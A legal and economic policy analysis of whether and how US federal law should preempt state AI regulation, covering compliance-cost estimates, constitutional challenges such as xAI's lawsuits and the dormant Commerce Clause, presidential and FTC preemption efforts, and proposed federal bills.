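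In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI calls the mental-health category "significantly overbroad". Bullock thinks Ball meant to stop states from regulating AI therapy, but the definition covers almost any psychological harm from AI. It would block safety tests for companion chatbots, which their makers do not sell as therapy. Bullock otherwise thinks the draft strikes roughly the right balance, but suggests two years might be better than three because AI changes so quickly.

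Ball and Rozenshtein conceded in 2024 that rules on use and rules on models overlap. The draft also keeps this overlap, because a company that trains and runs a chatbot is both a developer and a deployer.

A ban on rules for developers can weaken civil rights protection even if employers remain liable, because employers cannot correct a biased model themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this objection to the similar ban in the draft Great American AI Act.

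### How many businesses does each kind of law bind?

The closest official estimate of the compliance burden of a frontier law comes from a federal rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The rule would have required companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. The department expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

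California's rules on automated decisions cover far more businesses. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that the rules will apply to 5,233 firms. An earlier version could have covered up to 52,326.

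| | Proposed federal reporting rule | California's rules, first version | California's rules, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | 0 to 15 | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| First-year hours per business | 333, if it covered 15 | 240 to 360 | 240 to 360, if unchanged |
| First-year hours in total | 5,000 | 3.1 to 18.8 million | 1.3 to 1.9 million |

Ball is right about the difference in scale. Even the final version of California's rules would take at least 250 times as many hours as the federal proposal. SB 53 requires more of developers than the federal proposal did, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted while the bill was pending that leading companies already published some of the required information.

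However, a law can affect more businesses than it binds. If a state delayed the release of a frontier model by three months, every business that planned to use the model would have to wait, even though the law bound only one developer. SB 53 does not give California the power to delay releases. Ball's ranking is therefore more convincing for frontier laws that require only transparency than for those that restrict releases.

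### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in this debate comes from CCIA, a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with $561 billion from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper services from federal contractors.

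To calculate the tax revenue, CCIA starts with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of GDP. It adds a gain that grows to 1.5 percent, or $659 billion, in 2035, and assumes the government collects 17.3 percent of the gain each year.

The 1.5 percent comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) compares an economy that uses AI with one that doesn't. The calculation combines the share of work that AI could do profitably, the savings on that work, and how fast businesses adopt AI. It contains no term for state law, but CCIA attributes the whole gain to preemption. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to GDP while state AI laws remained in force.

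CCIA makes a milder assumption about federal contractors, that preemption would increase their use of AI by 20 percent. Since CCIA found that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive, this increase would raise the contractors' productivity by 3 percent and save $39 billion on $1.3 trillion of contracts. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 percent. But if preemption also increased the tax gain by only 20 percent, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, not $561 billion.

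Other estimates also make the $600 billion look too high. In a very preliminary analysis, Arnon found that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* puts the reduction in debt at roughly $435 billion. CCIA's figure for preemption alone is therefore larger than either estimate for AI as a whole. Both estimates may be too low because AI has improved so quickly. If AI's benefits are larger, delays would be more costly, but we still wouldn't know how much delay state laws cause.

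Six months earlier, the same economist had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The later estimate was more than twice as large, mainly because it used a different forecast of AI's economic benefits. Neither estimate separates consumer and employment laws from frontier laws, so neither can show which kind should give way.

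### What California's official estimate shows

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated the cost of its rules from the work they would require. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $835 million. The agency's 2025 estimate for the final version is $448 million over ten years, or about $86,000 per covered firm.

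The cost fell because the agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objects that this weakened the protections Californians had voted for. The rules may no longer cover an applicant whom software ranks last if a manager formally makes the rejection.

The automated-decision rules account for only 9 percent of the $4.8 billion cost of the agency's package, while cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent. Critics of state AI laws often don't separate the cost of the automated-decision rules from that of the package. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites annual costs of nearly $16,000 for a small business, which matches the agency's figure of $15,831 for the entire package.

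The same article says compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. That figure matches the upper limit of a European estimate for the EU's AI Act. In Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball uses that estimate too, but notes that the researchers thought 5 to 15 percent was more typical and made the estimate before ChatGPT existed.

Independent estimates are not always better. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of the first version of California's automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the official figures behind that estimate, $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, add up to $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion over ten years, about a ninth of Rinehart's total.

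Rinehart also asked three AI models to estimate the work involved. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 450 to 730 hours for the first year, and ChatGPT's ranged from 80 to 300. The official estimate could be too low, but these figures are guesses rather than records of the hours businesses spent.

The US Chamber of Commerce bases its national estimates on a study of Colorado's abandoned act. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) report that similar rules nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs if they slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, or up to 713,000 if they reduced productivity by 1 percent. Neither assumption comes from experience with the act. In the Chamber's survey, a third of small businesses said they would use AI less under rules like Colorado's and California's. This is some evidence for Ball's concern, although businesses may not do what they predict.

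CCIA assumes that state rules would affect AI adoption, while California's agency estimates the work needed to comply. Neither measures how many useful AI applications the rules would cause businesses to give up, or how much unfair treatment the rules would prevent.

### What the rules might prevent

An expensive rule can still be worth having. California's agency predicts $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from reduced cybercrime, but it could not put a value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. Those rules cost about $45 million a year, so they would break even if each year they prevented roughly 9,000 losses of $5,000, or fewer than two per covered firm. It is not known whether they will prevent that many.

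Ball doubts that the benefits justify the cost. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball cites a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by flawed facial recognition, and adds that victims of algorithmic discrimination can already use civil rights law. But the eight arrests are only the known cases, and people who lose a job or a loan because of software are less likely to find out why than people who are wrongly arrested.

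*Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* gives the example of a hiring tool that predicts attendance from past absences. The tool could reject people because of a disability or pregnancy, which may be illegal, and they might never find out. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions and lawsuits. It found that limited access to information and missing data on protected groups made such cases harder.

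Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, reply that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can run the same software repeatedly and measure the results, but cannot do that with a manager's judgement. This is a good argument when the investigator has access to the software, so it supports state rules that require businesses to keep records and let investigators test their systems more than it supports rules that require every business to predict all the ways AI could cause harm.

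Supporters of state rules also argue that these harms are happening now. Chen and Oduro (2025), in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, point to unfair decisions in government programmes, landlords' use of algorithms to set rents, and sexual images made without consent. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues that states have acted on jobs, housing and healthcare because there is no comprehensive federal law on AI or privacy. But Alvarez gives no figures for how often people complain about these harms, and notes that few of the state laws have taken effect.

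Remedies for such harms also usually come from state negligence, contract and consumer protection law. Ball's draft would keep those remedies, so this objection is stronger against the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked far more state laws. But Just Security points out that general laws may not address the features that make AI different. For example, a consumer protection law may let the attorney general sue over a deceptive chatbot but not require the developer to test it before releasing it.

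### What data would decide the matter?

Businesses must comply with California's automated-decision rules from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), so researchers will soon be able to test the rules' effects. They could ask firms of different sizes how much time and money they spend on compliance, and compare AI use in covered firms with AI use in similar firms outside the rules. If adoption slowed only in the covered firms, that would support Ball. Researchers could also ask frontier developers about their compliance time and spending to learn whether SB 53 burdens them as little as its supporters say.

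The benefits will be harder to measure. Complaints may rise after a law takes effect simply because people learn from notices that a business used AI. If complaints doubled from 500 to 1,000 a year but the share that investigators upheld fell from 40 percent to 15 percent, confirmed violations would fall from 200 to 150. Researchers would also need to know how often businesses reversed a decision after a challenge, and whether gaps between groups in hiring or lending had narrowed.

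## Which state AI laws does the US Constitution allow?

The Constitution probably allows most of the AI laws that states have passed. Laws that require layoff notices or regulate hiring software fall within the states' police power, and transparency requirements for frontier developers burden interstate commerce less than some state laws that the Supreme Court has upheld. Disclosure requirements are the most open to challenge, because a company can argue that being forced to publish information violates its freedom of speech. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have finally ruled on a state frontier AI law or on Colorado's rules for automated decisions.

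A company that challenges a state law usually brings several claims, since it has to win only one.

### Burdens on other states' commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court infers from this power a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has not acted.

A court first asks whether a state law discriminates against other states, and almost always strikes it down if it does. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on bringing in waste from other states, because New Jersey's own waste filled the landfills just as quickly. An AI law would discriminate if it required audits only of developers based in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z),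 that few recent AI bills do anything like this.

If the law treats everyone alike, the court applies the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and trucked them loose to its packing shed in California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Court held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". It sided with the company because a better reputation for Arizona's growers did not justify the cost of the plant.

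*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the most important recent case. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, and from those pigs' offspring. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to make most of the changes. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

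The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Four justices found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce, because farmers could convert all their barns, set some aside for California, or stop selling there. Justice Barrett thought the burden was substantial but that judges cannot weigh money against the humane treatment of animals. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Five justices therefore accepted that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six wanted to keep the *Pike* test. A challenge to a state AI law could still succeed, particularly if a judge found the law's benefits easier to measure than animal welfare.

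Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the choices the farmers had. They say a developer cannot guarantee that nobody in New York will use its model, especially if anyone can download it. It also cannot write a safety report that covers only one state, and if its product is free, it has no price to raise. They count worse products and compelled speech among the burdens of state laws, and doubt that the paperwork makes AI much safer. In their view, Congress's inaction does not give states the authority to pass sweeping AI laws.

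Rubenstein draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Congress's inaction. Until Congress regulates AI, states have "the legal and political remit" to do so, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing the dormant Commerce Clause. Rubenstein accepts that some state proposals may still violate it, but treats the doctrine as an occasional limit on state power, whereas a16z treats it as a guide to which level of government should regulate what.

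*Ross* supports Rubenstein's position. The four dissenters would only have sent the case back to a lower court, but Perault and Ramaswamy wrongly write that they would have invalidated the pork law. The a16z argument also addressed bills that have since changed. It was strongest against the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which could have stopped a developer in Washington State from releasing an open-weight model to anyone. The amended act has no such ban and exempts the small developers whom a16z wants to protect.

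Some lower courts still reject state laws that control transactions in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy report that a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 against a Minnesota law that governed what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers outside the state if the drug later reached a Minnesota consumer. A state's AI law could fail for the same reason if it set licensing terms between companies in other states, such as a model developer in Seattle and a customer in Texas.

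### Foreign affairs and national security

Courts can also strike down state laws because they interfere with foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts largely stopped buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Massachusetts. It reasoned that the president could not offer Burma full access to the American market in return for reform while one state kept its own restrictions.

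The Supreme Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), where no act of Congress conflicted with the state law. California required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through a voluntary process. The Court held, five to four, that California could not enforce its law because it undercut the president's approach.

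Like Ball and Rozenshtein, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that states lack classified intelligence. That is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not give a court grounds to strike down a state law on catastrophic risk as an intrusion on national security. The rulings in *Crosby* and *Garamendi* both depended on a federal policy that the state law obstructed, and neither barred states from a subject because federal officials knew more about it.

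The June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models comes closest to such a policy. If a state ordered Anthropic to publish technical details that the directive kept from foreigners, the state would lose in court. SB 53 avoids this conflict by letting developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security. A state law that forbade developers to sell to Chinese companies would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, since federal export controls already cover such sales and the president can change those controls during negotiations.

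*Garamendi* may matter more later, because the law the Court struck down there was a disclosure law. If the president agreed with other governments on how companies should report dangerous AI incidents, a developer could argue that California's different rules undercut the agreement. But the state could make a good counterargument from *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), where the Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's criminal procedure and treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow group of cases about settling claims with foreign countries. The September 2026 accord between President Trump and AI companies would not help the developer, because no foreign government is a party to it.

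### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome of a case often depends on which of three standards the court applies.

| Standard | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient review, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) | Factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome |
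| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that favour a viewpoint or make someone express an opinion | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer*, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose in the advertisement that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply the same lenient standard to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients that the state offered it. The Court's reasons were that the notice was about someone else's services and that abortion was a controversial subject.

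The wording of a bill can create a free-speech problem. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". The sponsors had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other legislators, and it passed almost unanimously. According to WXXI News, Hochul objected that the requirement would cover artistic and expressive content that nobody intends to be factual, and so might violate federal free-speech protections.

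The notice would be true and useful on a chatbot that answers medical questions, and requiring it there would probably be constitutional under *Zauderer*. ChatGPT already displays such a notice. It is hard to say what "inaccurate" would mean for a program that draws dragons, so a bill limited to products that answer factual questions would be much easier to defend. The veto rests on the governor's prediction of how courts would rule, and no judge has considered the question. Trade groups for companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill before the veto. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes to negotiate a new version in 2027.

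A more important test is under way in California, where AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague to follow.

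In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Bernal also cautioned that the company could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

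xAI appealed, and the appeal could affect the frontier laws too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, that the company wants strict scrutiny, and that California wants a more lenient standard. A broad ruling for xAI would threaten the transparency duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Intermediate scrutiny would leave those laws standing for now but give companies a better basis for suing. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

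On 9 November the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let California enforce only part of those climate rules. It allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Frontier laws require incident reports, which resemble reports of measured emissions, and frameworks explaining how a company judges catastrophic risk, which are closer to reports on financial risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject.

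State laws that restrict what AI may produce also face constitutional challenges. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people, has survived so far, but mainly because of timing. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI challenged it five days before it took effect on 1 August 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favoured the state, but did not decide whether xAI's free-speech claim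 was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

### Three laws put to the tests

The table applies these tests to California's layoff-notice law, Colorado's original rules on hiring algorithms and California's frontier law.

| Test | Layoff notice (SB 951) | Hiring algorithms (Colorado's 2024 act) | Frontier transparency (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against other states | None | None | None |
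| Burden on interstate commerce | Small; it covers workplaces in California | Moderate; vendors might redesign products they sell nationwide | Small; one framework can serve every state |
| Conflict with foreign policy | None | None | None so far |
| Compelled speech | Employers must state that AI caused a layoff | Notices, explanations and reports | Published views on catastrophic risk |
| Strongest objection | Compelled speech | Equal protection | Compelled speech |

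**The layoff notice** is the safest of the three. The number of jobs and the tasks involved are facts about the employer's own business, of the kind that *Zauderer* lets a state require. An employer could object that the cause of a layoff is a matter of opinion, and that the state is making it accept blame for replacing people with software. A federal appeals court accepted a similar objection in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), when it rejected a rule that made companies declare that their products had not been found free of minerals that financed war in Central Africa. But SB 951 leaves the employer to judge whether AI was a substantial cause.

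**The hiring rule** has been challenged under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which generally forbids a state to treat people differently by race without a compelling reason. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's 2024 act violated the clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. The department contends that companies would have to recalibrate their models by race and sex, and that in hiring any gain for one group is a loss for another (complaint summarised in National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). It also objects that the act exempted systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

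The department's argument against the exemption is more convincing than its argument against the whole act. Federal employment law has prohibited practices with an unjustified disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed such claims in housing, though it warned against numerical quotas. If a duty to avoid disparate impact were unconstitutional, much of that federal law would be in doubt. An employer can also often remove a disparity without sorting applicants by race, for example by dropping a question unrelated to the job. The objection is stronger against a law that penalises companies on statistics alone, and it hardly applies to one that only requires notice.

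xAI also challenged the Colorado act under the Commerce Clause, because it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident and might force the company to retrain its Grok model for the whole country. After *Ross*, out-of-state effects are not enough by themselves. A court would want to know whether xAI really had to retrain Grok, or could instead forbid customers to use it for decisions about people in Colorado.

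**California's frontier law, SB 53,** is most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. California can reply that the law does not dictate a company's views, since a company that considers the risk trivial may say so. Preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as a state could have, but California would still have to show that publication helps prevent them. Confidential incident reports are easier to defend than public frameworks, so a court could strike down the publication requirement but let state officials keep receiving the reports, which would leave the public less informed.

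### Can the president displace state law?

State law normally yields to a federal statute, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. Under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to act. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to try to reduce state AI regulation without a new statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices, routes and services.

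An executive order cannot invalidate a state statute, as Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes, though it can discourage legislators from passing new ones. This order relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies.

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, a memo by Attorney General Pam Bondi directs it to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal. Judges decide whether the task force's arguments are right.

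The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds (money not needed to build networks) from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021. Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Congress set that condition itself, but it attached no condition about AI laws to the broadband money, so a state that lost its share could argue that the president had no power to add one.

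No state seems to have had the chance to make that argument in the order's first six months. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous laws and publish the funding condition by 11 March, but had done neither by 22 June, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, but could not start until Commerce finished its list. Meanwhile, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

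### The Colorado suits

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the state's 2024 act had taken effect. The Justice Department joined on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) records how it got in. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that it certifies as important. This may be why the department's own complaint says nothing about interstate commerce, which the executive order had emphasised.

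No judge found Colorado's act unconstitutional, though WLF counts the case as the task force's first win. Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and the court approved the pause on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

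The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it protects companies from the law that Governor Polis signed on 14 May. Suppose Colorado adopts its final rules on 15 December 2026 and the court decides on 1 March 2027. xAI would have until 12 January to file. The new law takes effect on 1 January, but companies could ignore it without penalty until 15 March. As of mid-November, the docket contained no request for an injunction.

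The replacement removes most of what the Justice Department attacked, since the diversity exemption has no purpose without the duty to prevent discrimination. xAI may amend its complaint, but a challenge to the new law would have to focus on the notices and explanations, which raise questions of speech and burden more than of race. The suit probably sped up the rewrite, since legislators introduced the bill four days after the court's order, but it was not the only cause. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) traces the bill to a working group that Polis convened the previous autumn, after an earlier attempt to amend the act failed.

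The federal government may find it harder to sue a state when no company is also suing. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed its case against Michigan's cage-free egg rules because it had not shown that the rules harmed the government itself (CBS News, *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*, 2026). Other judges may disagree, and the government has won cases against states whose laws obstructed a federal programme, such as immigration enforcement. There is no comparable federal programme for AI. In Minnesota the Justice Department again supported a suit that xAI had started (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

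### Can the Federal Trade Commission do it?

Executive Order 14365 also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The theory is that an accurate model may produce different results for different groups, and that if a state makes the developer remove the difference, the model's output becomes false. Selling that output would deceive customers, so a company could not obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law would override the state law.

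On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement along these lines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed its act, the statement's main example. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

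The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied in its comments that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Its president, Alan Butler, had objected to the executive order, arguing that a US president cannot eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI.

An agency can displace state law with a binding regulation if Congress has given it the power, so EPIC's claim is slightly too broad. But a policy statement is not a binding regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. One reason was that the agency had not asked for comments on the declaration, whereas the FTC has asked for comments on its statement. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no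 longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FTC would have to persuade them that its theory is right.

The FTC would have difficulty showing that most hiring laws require deception. If an employer stops its software from using applicants' zip codes because Illinois forbids using them as a stand-in for race, the ranking changes, but nobody has told the employer or the applicants anything untrue. The FTC would have a better case against a state that required a chatbot to give false answers to factual questions. Colorado's act did not expressly require this.

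State attorneys general have responded by appealing to Congress, which could settle the matter by statute. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked congressional leaders for federal safety testing and incident reporting, and for a ban on federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also want the power to enforce the federal rules.

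## How would proposed federal laws divide the work?

Congress can override state AI laws even where the Constitution would otherwise allow them. Four proposals since 2025 would each block different kinds of state AI laws, though none had become law as of early December 2026. A ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI, with some exceptions. The White House wants to stop states from regulating AI development or unduly burdening AI's use. The Great American AI Act would bar state laws on model development for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding to developers' duties on three subjects.

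### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have blocked state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have spared generally applicable laws. Otherwise, it would have treated a rule on how a developer trains a model the same as a rule on how a landlord uses one.

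The moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" at the federal level (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Its supporters shortened it from ten years to five, seeking a compromise, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### The White House framework

The framework of 20 March 2026 is a four-page list of recommendations to Congress, not a bill. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes its main provisions. States could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model. They could still use their police powers to enforce generally applicable laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) adds that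 states would keep control of their own use of AI and of zoning, including where companies build data centres.

The framework would override state laws on the use of AI that impose an "undue burden". The phrase comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, but Just Security objects that the framework keeps only half of the *Pike* balancing test, counting a law's burden but not its benefits. Suppose a state's audit rule costs companies $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm. A court applying *Pike* would weigh both amounts, but under the framework as written it might consider only the $10 million. Congress could fix this by telling courts to weigh a law's benefits against its burden.

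The only new duties the framework would place on developers concern child safety. It opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules and favors relying on existing agencies and industry standards. Lennett describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as one attempt to turn the administration's wishes into law. The bill offers more than the framework in exchange for preemption, including protections for children and creative workers.

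### The Great American AI Act

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before making the model available, such as choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to invite comments before introducing a bill.

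The section would preserve generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. It would expire after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would "freeze state laws on the topic", which is broader than the text. A state could still pass a new law on AI in hiring after the draft took effect, as long as the law did not regulate how developers build models.

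Trahan had opposed preemption without strong federal rules, and she told Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium". Under her draft, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors every six months. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

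The expiry date was meant to bring Congress back to the subject. Trahan contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post and that Congress never had to renew. But if Congress did nothing, the federal audit requirement would expire on the same day as the bar on state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It divides responsibility by subject instead of by stage. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

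- disclosure of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States could still regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, set conditions for their own AI purchases, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

The June draft contains the three-year bar that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised at the December panel. The July bill is narrower, but its Section 9 has no expiry date and would last until Congress changed it.

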